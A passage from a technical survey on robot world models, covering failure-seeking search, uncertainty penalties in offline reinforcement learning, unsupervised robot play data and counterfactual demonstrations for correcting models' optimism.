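Here ε is the random noise from which a diffusion model generates its video. Once the starting images and commands are fixed, the noise alone determines which future appears. StressDream generates a video, uses a vision-language model to score whether it matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and adjusts the noise to raise that score. Another term in the objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise tends to produce implausible videos.

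Seo and colleagues fine-tuned the Ctrl-World model on about 150 recordings of each of six tasks, including failures. On 100 recorded failures, the StressDream search raised the share that the model predicted from 54% to 94%. They then used the search to train a policy on successful demonstrations, reducing a demonstration's weight from 1 to 0.1 if the search found a plausible future in which the same actions failed. For example, a person might have dropped an open bag from too high and spilled nothing only by luck. The policy's success rate on the robot rose from 39% to 71%.

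The 94% figure covers only real failures, but a search for failures could also raise false alarms about safe actions. Seo and colleagues checked for these with a simulated car whose true dynamics they knew, and StressDream produced few. Another weakness of worst-case planning is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Grips A and B can both fail, so their worst outcomes are the same even though A works far more often.

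StressDream also depends on the training data. When Seo and colleagues steered a driving model towards collisions, a version that had not trained on collisions could not produce them. Its steered samples matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from a version that had trained on them. If the data contains no losses, a planner needs a reason other than a predicted loss to avoid an action that would lead to one.

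### Uncertainty as a cost

Two methods published in May 2020 use the model's uncertainty as that reason. Both are for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

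For the cup, suppose success is worth 1 and λ is 1. The side grip (A) is common in the data, so suppose its u is 0.05, and the rim grip (B) is rare, with a u of 0.7. A then scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 and B scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the planner correctly chooses A. The penalty makes both scores cautious underestimates, since the true success rates are 0.8 and 0.3.

Yu and colleagues prove that this holds generally if u is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and if λ is large enough to convert that distance into lost reward. Let U(π) be the total of u along the rollouts of a policy π in the model, with later steps counting for less. The return (total reward) that the model predicts for π can then differ from the true return by at most λU(π). If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, it follows that

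true return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π ≥ true return of π − 2λU(π).

The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue π by λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount. If π is the policy that made the recordings, the model should be accurate on its behaviour, so U(π) is small and the new policy should be at least nearly as good as π.

The assumptions are hard to meet. If rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the general formula sets λ at 99. An error estimate of 0.01 then produces a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ. They set u to the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to exceed the true error.

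In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide situations and actions into known and unknown. If a policy takes an unknown action, the rollout moves permanently to a state called HALT and the policy receives a large negative reward. In practice, they train four models and label an action unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The rim grip would lead to HALT even if its predicted success rate were 90%. MOPO is more lenient and lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar situations if the reward is high enough.

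MOReL's guarantee limits how far a policy's true value can fall below its value in the pessimistic model. Apart from a term for errors in the starting state, the limit is

2γRα / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and α is the largest prediction error allowed in the known region. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 19,800α. Total returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee is worthless unless α is below about 0.01. An action has to be very well known to count as known.

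Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid a loss in the worst case when the best policy sometimes visits situations missing from the data. In the environments they construct to show this, the minimum loss grows with the frequency of those visits, up to a point. Pessimism can keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations without providing the missing information about them.

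*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both proofs assume the reward is known. In many video world models, a program instead calculates the reward from the generated images, so a hallucinated grasp can earn the same reward as a real one.

### Results on simulated robots

Both papers report results on recordings of three simulated walking or running robots from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table averages the scores over the three robots. It also includes MBPO, the penalty-free method that MOPO extends, and BRAC-v, which uses no world model and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

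| Source of the recordings | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 13.5 |
| One partly trained policy | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 53.0 |
| All stages of a policy's training | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 15.9 |
| Partly trained policy plus an expert | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 37.6 |

The penalty raised the average score for every kind of recording. MOPO did worst relative to BRAC-v when the recordings came from one partly trained policy, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in those recordings varied too little. Individual results were noisy, and the penalty sometimes lowered the score. On recordings of a one-legged hopping robot controlled by partly trained and expert policies, MOPO scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. MOReL's higher scores don't prove that ending rollouts works better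 than a penalty, because the two systems also use different models and training algorithms.

Kidambi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by removing the safeguards from their own system. Without them, the system learned policies about as good as those of earlier methods. But after a few hundred more rounds of training, performance in the true simulator often fell sharply on three of the four robots, as the policies increasingly exploited the model's errors. With the safeguards, performance rose almost steadily.

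The safeguards did not compensate for poor data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced recordings of a partly trained policy with the same number of recordings of an untrained one, the return on a four-legged robot fell from 3,663 to 1,001.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Both methods work only if uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. Suppose every model in an ensemble trained on the same few rim grips, all successful. They might all predict 90% success for B, and u could be 0.05 for both actions. A would then score 0.75 and B 0.85. Raising λ would not help, because it would lower both scores equally.

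Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar problem with physical conditions. They trained three predictors on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, and then made the floor slippery so that the block kept sliding after a push. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement between the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in only 2% of the slippery runs, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5% in normal runs. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

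The predictors used the block's position but ignored how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would show a change in friction. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, since none of its members would use the relevant information. The evidence comes from one simulated task, and the predictors had far less training than the original model, but the original model also ignored the block's response.

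Disagreement is a better sign of error near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test of five predictors of a similar design. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Khan and Šiljak found that the correlation also faded to near zero over the long rollouts that planners rely on to compare actions, even under normal conditions.

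One response is to compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. On the slippery floor, the prediction error rose to 2.08 times its usual level, which revealed the change. But the robot can measure this error only after it has acted, which is soon enough to correct the next push of a block but too late to avoid dropping a glass.

### Good actions that nobody tried

Pessimism can also be too strong. Suppose a third way of lifting the cup, from below, works 95% of the time but is as rare in the recordings as the rim grip. If the model predicts 90% and u is 0.7, this lift's score is 0.2, the same as B's, so the scores don't distinguish the best action from the worst. The planner can only discover that lifting from below works better by trying it, which is why the curiosity methods described earlier reward uncertainty instead of penalising it.

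How much this matters depends on how well the model generalises. Yu and colleagues trained MOPO on recordings of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, then changed the reward so that it also had to jump. The new policy scored 4,017, against 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 without the penalty. In a second test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run (2,312), while the version without a penalty scored 14. A moderate penalty therefore doesn't always prevent new behaviour and can even make it possible, at least when the new movements resemble the old ones.

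Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used five predictors and the MOPO penalty to train walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a world model. When the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 1, the robot walked, but at 2 or more it stood still or barely moved. A weight of 1 may not suit another robot or task, and choosing it required tests outside the model, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

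Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the real robot and ran it on the hardware. The recordings came from a competent walking policy and gave the world model no examples of falls or collisions. The penalty kept the new policy close to the recorded way of walking. They report that this was not enough for fully stable training, partly because the real data did not record when the feet touched the ground. Adding simulated data with contact labels made training more stable.

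*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that this system's uncertainty estimates are far too small over long rollouts. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. One reason is that the five predictors share most of a single network and can disagree only about information that the shared part retains. Another is that the program feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences never build up. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the share to 33%.

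### Scoring each imagined rollout

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, don't rely on disagreement. They train a separate network to recognise unreliable video. To create its training data, they replay recorded actions in the world model and compare the generated video with the real one on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The network learns to predict the resulting hallucination score H, from 0 to 1, without access to the real video. During policy training, each short segment of a rollout earns

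adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose H is 0.1 for the side grip and 0.8 for the rim grip. With α = 0.1, the rim grip still wins, by 0.83 to 0.79. With α = 0.3, the side grip wins by 0.78 to 0.68. Because the formula multiplies the reward, it leaves a reward of zero unchanged and reduces only the value of imagined successes, which suits a model that is too optimistic.

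On 50 human-labelled video segments, the network gave a hallucinated segment a higher score than a sound one about 94% of the time. Training policies in the world model raised their average success rate across three groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator from 48.7% to 60.9% without the hallucination score and to 63.7% with it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the score.

The benefit also varied between tasks. With α = 0.3, the hallucination score raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on tasks that vary the layout of objects, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on tasks that vary the goal. Raising α to 1 increased success on the goal tasks to 66.2%, so the penalty had probably been too weak there. On a real G1 humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for training without the score and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could easily be due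 to chance.

Unlike an ensemble, Chen and colleagues' network learns from the model's actual mistakes and can therefore flag an error that several models would share. But those mistakes come from replaying recorded actions, so the network may be unreliable on unrecorded actions.

### Retraining on the policy's own mistakes

The coverage bound suggests another remedy: recording what the policy does and adding it to the training data. If these recordings make up a fraction m of the data, every situation the policy visits has a share of at least m p(x), so the ratio C is at most 1/m. In the earlier example, where C was 50, taking half of the data from the policy's own behaviour would reduce C to 2 or less. The retrained model may still make errors on the new data, but its training error now includes them. When the policy changes, p(x) changes too, and the limit no longer applies until someone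 records more data.

*World-VLA-Loop* repeats this cycle. Its world model first trains on 35,000 simulated recordings that include many near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside an object. For each new task, it then trains on roughly 50 successes and 50 failures. The model predicts both the video and whether the task succeeds, and a vision-language-action policy trains on those predictions. The improved policy then runs on the real robot, and its successes and near misses are added to the training data for the next round.

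One of the real tasks was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, which the world model wrongly predicted would work. Recordings of this mistake corrected the model, and the next policy pushed the cube properly. Success on this task rose from 26.7% to 40.0% after one round and 53.3% after two. On another task, placing a cup on a plate, success rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%.

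Each round of policy training started from the original policy, so the second improvement cannot be due to longer training. It could be partly due to chance, since it amounts to four more successes in 30 attempts on each task. The experiment also didn't test whether the same number of recordings from another source would have worked as well.

Near misses seem especially important. When the researchers left them out of the fine-tuning data, the share of test cases in which the generated video showed the correct outcome fell from 90–92% to 54–66%. Leaving them out also reduced the amount of training data, which may account for some of the fall.

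With this approach, the robot has to make its mistakes in the real world. That is acceptable with a cube and a dustpan, but less so with a full glass above an expensive machine. The approach also captures only the failures that occur. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) notes that rarer kinds of failure may remain underrepresented even after repeated physical runs. If the glass spills 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that 30 attempts will include no spill, in which case the retrained model may still predict a gain of 5.

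## Data from robots that play without supervision

Retraining a world model on a policy's own mistakes usually requires someone to watch the robot, label each outcome and put the objects back. Some laboratories avoid most of this work by letting robots handle objects unsupervised for hours. Roboticists call the recordings play data if the robot interacts with objects in varied ways instead of practising one set task. These recordings contain many failures, because the robots often fail and nobody has a reason to delete the failed attempts.

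### From random grasps to proposed tasks

Early experiments concentrated on grasping because a robot can tell by itself whether it is holding something, as one of the two surveys titled *Physical AI* explains. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed robot grasp at random points on a cluttered table, while a force sensor in the gripper showed whether it had picked anything up. People only switched the robot on and put out the objects. The robot made about 50,000 attempts over 700 hours. Only 8% of the 40,287 random attempts succeeded, so the data was mostly failures, unlike a set of demonstrations, which is mostly successes.

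Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, used between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and recorded over 800,000 grasp attempts. About half the attempts used random commands, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The rest used the latest version of a network that estimated whether a proposed motion would end in a successful grasp. This network was a very narrow world model, since it predicted one outcome instead of the next image. When the network was trained on an eighth of the data, the robots failed in 47.5% of test grasps, compared with 17.5% when it was trained on all of it. The later attempts also had more steps and succeeded more often, so the two training sets differed in more than size.

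In *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016) recorded ten robot arms pushing hundreds of objects in bins. They trained a model on 57,000 pushes to predict the images that would follow from given commands, and it also worked on unfamiliar objects. Pushes without a goal suit this purpose because they pair similar scenes with many different commands. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) then used video prediction to plan pushes on a real robot.

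Most household tasks are harder to automate than grasping or pushing. The other *Physical AI* survey gives the example of washing a cup, which has no simple test of success and no simple way to restore the scene. It also describes RoboCat, a later system that used learned success detectors and reset policies, so a robot that had inserted a gear would take it out again.

Language models then made it possible to automate the choice of task. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to describe what each robot's camera showed and a language model to propose things to do there. The team collected 77,000 episodes in seven months with 53 robots in four office buildings. The success rate was 82% when people controlled the robots, 21% for a scripted picking program and 4.7% for RT-2, an early vision-language-action model working far outside its training conditions.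 One person supervised three to five mobile robots. The language model's prompt included rules against, for example, handling sharp objects, but prompting can't guarantee that a model will follow such rules, so the team added conventional safety controls.

In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) collected robot data without scene resets. After each attempt, a vision-language model checked which tasks on a prepared list were possible with the objects in their current positions, and the program chose the one the robots had attempted least. Plexiglass barriers kept objects on the tables overnight. Five robot arms recorded about 30,500 attempts. Training on the successful attempts from each scene raised the average success rate across ten scenes from 28% to 57%.

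### How PlayWorld collects its data

These language-guided systems collected data to improve policies. PlayWorld, which Yin and colleagues published in March 2026, uses similar methods to train a world model. Each round of collection works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the current camera image and checks whether any object has left a taped square on the table.
2. If one has, the instruction is to move it back towards the centre. Otherwise, the vision-language model makes up a short task, such as stacking one block on another, and varies the wording.
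3. A vision-language-action model, a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, attempts the task.
4. The next round starts with the objects wherever they ended up.

Limits on each joint prevent drastic movements. The system has run for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, although people still monitored it and reset the scene occasionally.

The varied wording is meant to produce failures. The policy handles familiar instructions well, such as putting the carrot in the white bowl. An instruction to slide the carrot near "the beige container" describes much the same scene in less familiar words, and the policy's behaviour becomes less predictable. It might push the carrot, grip it badly or knock the bowl. Zholus and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when π0.5 failed every trial that used the verb "lift". This sensitivity was a defect in their test, but it is useful for collecting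 varied data.

The resulting mistakes resemble those of a working policy. A policy that misunderstands an instruction usually still approaches an object and touches it, whereas an arm that receives random joint commands spends much of its time moving through empty space. Each attempt also begins where the last one ended, so objects reach positions that an operator might never set up.

Yin and colleagues considered rewarding the robot for seeking out situations where the world model was uncertain, as curiosity methods do. They found this difficult to run reliably on a real robot, because the model needs frequent updates and each update changes the reward.

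### From familiar clips to unusual ones

Much of the play data shows the arm moving freely or holding something still. To keep these scenes from dominating, Yin and colleagues change the mix of training examples as training proceeds. They first use CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, to describe short clips of successful demonstrations. For each task, a clustering program groups these descriptions around five typical stages of success, c₁ to c₅. Each clip o from the play data then receives the score

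d(o) = min over k of ‖f(o) − c_k‖,

where f(o) is its CLIP description. The score is the distance from the clip to the nearest typical stage of success.

They sort the clips into five groups by this distance. At the start of training, the groups supply 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the examples, from nearest to farthest. By the end, they supply 10%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 25%, so the combined share of the two most unusual groups rises from 10% to 50%.

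A clip's distance from success is only a rough guide to how hard it is to predict. A clip of an arm resting in an odd corner may be far from every successful stage and still be easy to predict. A near miss may also look almost the same as a good grasp. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the settings noticeably affect the model, and the method still needs a few demonstrations to define success.

### Six hours of demonstrations, human play and robot play

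To find out whether the source of the data matters, they collected six hours each of task demonstrations, human play and robot play. In human play, operators controlled the robot and interacted with the objects however they liked. The objects were a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, a pair of blocks, and a towel. All the models started from the same version of Ctrl-World, already trained on DROID.

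The test used 533 clips, most of them from policies attempting tasks. People sorted the clips into successes and five kinds of difficult contact. Each world model generated a video from the real commands, and a program compared it with the real video using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better). The last two columns show the results with 30 hours of robot play.

| Type of clip | Demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h | Robot play with changing mix |
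|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With equal hours of data, models trained on robot play and on demonstrations predicted successes almost equally well. Compared with demonstrations, robot play reduced the error by about 18% on missed grasps and 13% on slips, as we would expect if demonstrations lack failures. Yin and colleagues also report that the models trained on human data often drifted towards familiar outcomes, and that hallucinated success was the most common mistake.

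The choice of test clips may explain part of the advantage. Of the 533 clips, 122 came from π0.5, the same kind of policy that collected the play data, so the robot-play model may have trained on movements unusually similar to those in the test. Background pixels can also dominate LPIPS, as they can other whole-image scores.

Increasing robot play from 6 to 30 hours reduced error most on successes, by 13%. It reduced error on missed grasps by only 3% and slightly increased it on collisions. The model had apparently learned most of what it would learn about missed grasps from this kind of play in the first six hours. Changing the training mix made little further difference to LPIPS scores, none of which moved by more than 0.004, but another measure of image similarity improved in every category.

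Yin and colleagues say that adding more human demonstrations brought only marginal gains, while adding robot play kept helping up to 30 hours. But they collected only six hours of demonstrations, so it is unknown how a model trained on 30 hours of them would have done. Comparing the two at equal hours may make demonstrations look better than they are in practice, because six hours of teleoperation takes an operator six hours, while a robot can play for most of a night without one.

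They also tested objects that were absent from training. When they used all of the available training objects instead of none, the error fell from 0.099 to 0.071 on unfamiliar fruit and from 0.098 to 0.064 on unfamiliar blocks. A model can evidently transfer some of what it learns about contact to new objects. Using only a third of the training objects achieved 69% of the improvement on fruit and 78% of the improvement on blocks.

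### Human play and policy evaluation

The data sources also differed when the models had to respond to policies instead of replaying recorded commands. This test used 18 policies, some of them diffusion policies trained from scratch and the others fine-tuned versions of π0, an earlier vision-language-action model. They had trained on demonstrations that varied in amount and quality, so they succeeded at different rates and failed in different ways. The correlation of 0.88 with real success rates mentioned earlier came from this test, and pooling several tasks may have inflated it. Yin and colleagues examined several of the policies more closely and found that the predicted mix of failure types also broadly matched the real one.

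The model trained on human play often produced blurry video and gave the worst policy evaluations, even though it had lower LPIPS than the demonstration-trained model on every kind of difficult contact. The suggested explanation is that people at play move the robot in ways that policies don't, so the data's added variety is in the wrong actions. In terms of the coverage bound described earlier, the situations that a policy visits can make up a very small share of a broad dataset. Bateman and colleagues suspected something similar when curiosity-driven data made their model worse.

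This explanation is plausible but untested. Six hours of highly varied human play may also have given the model too few examples of each kind of movement, in which case more hours would help. In Hansen and Wang's simulated tasks, human play improved predictions more than any other single source did, so it isn't always poor training data. A direct test would compare recordings that are equally varied but differ in how closely their actions resemble those of the policies being evaluated.

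*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou et al., 2026) combines human-controlled and autonomous play. A person wearing a sensor glove controls a robot hand and turns a cube for some minutes without a goal. A policy learns to imitate this play and then continues by itself for hours, producing recordings for a world model. When the robot later has to turn the cube to a requested position, the same policy suggests actions and the world model predicts which will work best. The planner therefore considers only actions similar to those in the training data.

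As autonomous play on the real hand grew from 0.54 to 5.11 hours, the average error in the cube's predicted rotation fell from 35.0° to 28.4°. Most of the gain came in the first two hours. Progress was modest, since predicting that the cube would not move gives an error of 38.6°.

In simulation, He and colleagues also compared two policies that imitated human play about equally well. One always gave the same response to the same situation, while the other, a diffusion policy, could vary its response. The first covered 88% of the cube's possible orientations but only 55% of the possible movements between them. The diffusion policy covered 99% of the orientations and 84% of the movements. A dataset can therefore include most of an object's orientations and still lack many of the changes that a world model has to predict.

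On the real hand, random joint movements never brought the cube close to a requested orientation. Turning the cube at random, at the same average speed as the play policy, brought it within 0.4 radians (about 23°) of the target in 6.3% of trials. The play policy did so in 20.9% of trials on its own and in 68.6% when the world model chose among the policy's suggestions. Learned play therefore produced more useful movement than random motion, but He and colleagues did not train separate world models on data from each. They also call the hardware results provisional.

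### Training a policy inside PlayWorld

In their training experiments, Yin and colleagues started with diffusion policies that had learned from 5 to 10 demonstrations. They left the policies unchanged and trained a small network to choose starting noise that would lead to better actions. Another network provided the reward by estimating from the predicted images how much closer the robot had come to finishing the task.

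Training in the world model started from 10 to 20 arrangements of the objects. The improvement of up to 65% mentioned earlier was measured in real-world tests of 20 trials each. The robot learned to hold a carrot in a more stable place when removing it from a bowl. The policies also learned to recover from mistakes in ways the demonstrations did not show, such as scooping.

The gains were smaller with the model trained on demonstrations, and policy training became unstable. That model did not predict some failures, so the policy was rewarded for actions that don't work, and its real success rate fell. Planners that search for the best predicted result can exploit a model's errors in the same way, as described earlier.

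In several runs with the models trained on human data, policies learned to exploit the model through actions that made sense only inside it, yet these policies still worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies had also learned something useful, and that the harmful behavior applied only to situations that never arise in reality. They also warn that training for too long inside a world model can reduce real success, because even small errors in depth or contact change which attempts count as successful. They recommend stopping early based on real tests, so training inside the model reduces the need for robot trials but doesn't remove it.

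### Keeping robots running

*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a robot working without constant help by using six tasks that reset each other. For example, once the robot has moved a toy pineapple from the table to a shelf, it can move the pineapple from the shelf to a bowl. Even after dropping an object, the robot can usually attempt another task. For each attempt, the system adapts one of the task's ten demonstrations to the objects' current positions. In about 26 hours, the robot made 1,946 attempts and completed 1,085, and people intervened five times for a total of about one minute.

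Most of those interventions happened because a bowl had fallen from the shelf and landed upside down, and the single arm generally couldn't turn it back over. On two other occasions, the robot righted the bowl by accident while squeezing it against the shelf. Liang and colleagues trained policies only on the successful attempts, but the 861 failures and the two accidental recoveries would also be valuable for training a world model.

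*RADAR* (2026) restores the scene by undoing the robot's steps in reverse order. If the robot has put a cup in a box and closed the lid, it has to open the lid before it can take out the cup. *RoboClaw* (2026) builds resets into data collection by pairing actions so that one undoes the other. In both systems, the robot performs the reset and can fail at it.

*Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) describes a simpler method that uses random movements. An operator first moves the arm around to establish a safe area. The program then generates random paths, and if a path would keep the gripper above a certain height for too long, it forces the gripper down to touch something. A person adds, removes or shuffles objects about every 30 minutes. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a separate planner brings the gripper to a promising point of contact, and a policy trained on videos of people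 then provides the movements. The robot collected about 400 episodes in three hours, including natural failures.

Large fleets produce data much faster, but they also require more human work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day on which 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes of packaging phones. Something broke down or lost its connection every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time because the other robots kept working. Operators had to label outcomes, reset scenes and watch for danger while the fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute. The robots were practising a set task, so their recordings are less varied than recordings of play.

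A world model can reduce some of this supervision. According to *Physical AI*, the Sirius-Fleet system uses one to predict whether a robot's next actions are likely to fail, and prompts a person to step in if they are. The model has to predict failures correctly for this to work, so one trained mostly on successes would be a poor choice.

### Outcomes that play rarely reaches

Even a full day of unsupervised play can miss an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. PlayWorld makes many ordinary failures more common by giving its policy unfamiliar instructions, but this doesn't necessarily help with failures that depend on other conditions, such as a worn gripper or an oily cup. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recordings are redundant because the system doesn't look for data the world model lacks.

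Safety measures can remove from the training data the events that a model most needs to predict. A robot that always moves objects back to the middle of the table will seldom knock one off the edge, and joint limits that prevent violent movements also prevent violent collisions. Laboratories have good reason to use unbreakable objects, such as plush toys, for unattended play, but the recordings then don't show how fragile objects such as glasses break.

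PlayWorld also depends on an already capable policy. π0.5 can keep play going because it follows many instructions and can bring stray objects back. A much weaker policy might repeatedly miss the same block all night. When Liang and colleagues tried ordinary diffusion policies on scenes from their play sessions, they did worse than the team's own system at every task, even with 141 to 202 demonstrations each instead of ten. Tilted bowls and tangled objects were too unlike the demonstrations. Play creates the unusual situations that a world model needs, but a robot has to cope with them to continue playing.

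Most of these systems have also run in only a few laboratory scenes. Levine and colleagues expected that grasps recorded on flat surfaces would transfer poorly to shelves, and PlayWorld's three sets of objects on a table leave out most of what a household robot would encounter. AutoRT covered far more places, but with closer human supervision. Play may also lack the structure of purposeful tasks, according to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). For example, a robot that chooses a new short task each minute is unlikely to pack a suitcase by chance. The survey recommends combining play with demonstrations.

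Long sessions also wear down the hardware. The grippers used by Levine and colleagues wore at different rates over several months, until their fingers had visibly different shapes. This made the data more varied, and the grasping network learned to correct for these differences using images of the gripper as it moved. However, wear adds another hidden condition for a world model that predicts many steps ahead.

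## Running altered versions of successful demonstrations

Robots that play without supervision seldom face exactly the same situation twice, so their recordings rarely show what two different actions would do from one starting point. A laboratory can make that comparison by changing some of the commands in a successful demonstration and running the altered version from the same start. In October 2026, *World Models Dream of Success* presented a method of this kind, CureWM, for correcting world models that have already been released. The paper includes a short proof about recordings with only one action per situation, which are also the subject of the bound that Bateman and colleagues proved.

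### Why a model can ignore actions

Suppose each recording consists of a situation x, an action a and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose also that each situation appears with only one action, π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) and define a second one that receives only the situation:

h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

In every recorded example a = π(x), so h makes the same prediction as f and has the same training error. But h doesn't take the action as an input, so its prediction stays the same when only the action changes.

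Adding failures to the data doesn't guarantee that a model learns what actions do. For example, an operator might close the gripper in every recording, lifting the cup when the gripper is centred and missing it when the gripper is 3 cm to the left. A model can fit these recordings from the gripper's position alone. It would then predict a lift from the centred position even if the command was to keep the fingers open.

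The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training may not produce it. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so it may learn what opening the fingers does in one recording and apply this in another. Operators and policies also vary their actions, which violates the proof's assumption. The proof concerns a simplified predictor of success or failure, while most world models predict images.

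Some real models do respond weakly to actions, though. Cosmos Policy is a model that outputs robot actions, predicted images and an estimate of how well the task will go. The CureWM researchers took the commands from 40 recordings and froze them, reversed them or changed them to open both grippers. They then gave the edited commands to a version of the model trained for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, and its estimates changed by less than 0.01. Nobody ran the edited commands, but a robot that stops moving would presumably fail most tasks. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that such a model can still have a low prediction error because training measures the error only for the recorded action, while a planner has to compare that action with others.

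Now suppose the data also include a pair of runs from the same situation, in which one action succeeds and another fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success, p. With the usual logarithmic loss, its total error on the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p).

This total error is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2 log 2, about 1.39. A predictor that gives the good action an 88% chance of success and the bad one 12% has a total error of about 0.26, so training now favours models that use the action. The effect is weak if pairs are rare. When 1% of the examples belong to such pairs, they add about 0.007 to the average error of a model that ignores actions.

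### How CureWM builds its training data

The method creates these pairs from existing demonstrations:

1. Divide a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place, and choose a point at which to intervene.
2. From that point on, apply one of six alterations, such as a weaker grip or an early release, at several severities. The alterations come from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.
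3. Run each version from the original starting position, in a simulator or on a robot, and record the images, the actions and the outcome.
4. Keep a type of alteration only if its failure rate never falls as the severity rises.
5. Fine-tune the released model on the new failures and successes together with its original data, without changing its design or training objective.

Running each version matters because altered commands often still work. In the main tests, which used a group of simulated tasks with varied goals called LIBERO-Goal, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs in the test set succeeded. Weakening the grip caused no failures in 56 runs at a severity of 0.4, but 40 failures in 56 runs at 0.6. Even at full severity, 53% of runs across the six types of alteration succeeded. These results add to the doubts about the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which does not check altered commands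 by running them, although its robot and tasks were different.

Cosmos Policy's estimate of success is a value V. In training, the target for V is 0 in a failed run. In a successful run, it is the final reward, reduced for each step that remains. Optimism is the share of verified failures for which V is above 0.5. The success–failure gap compares a successful action a⁺ with a failing action a⁻ from the same situation:

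gap = average of [V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)].

A model that gives every action a value of 0.6 has an optimism of 100%, and one that gives every action 0.1 has an optimism of 0%. Both have a gap of zero, because neither distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

### Results on simulated tasks

The researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes from altered LIBERO-Goal demonstrations to 2,000 official training records. The official records already included 300 failed policy runs, and repeating those runs more often hardly changed the model's optimism (78.3%). The table compares CureWM with a baseline given the same number of extra training steps on the official records alone. "Ranking" is the probability that a random success receives a higher value than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successful altered runs with a value of 0.5 or less.

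| LIBERO tasks | Optimism | Success–failure gap | Ranking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
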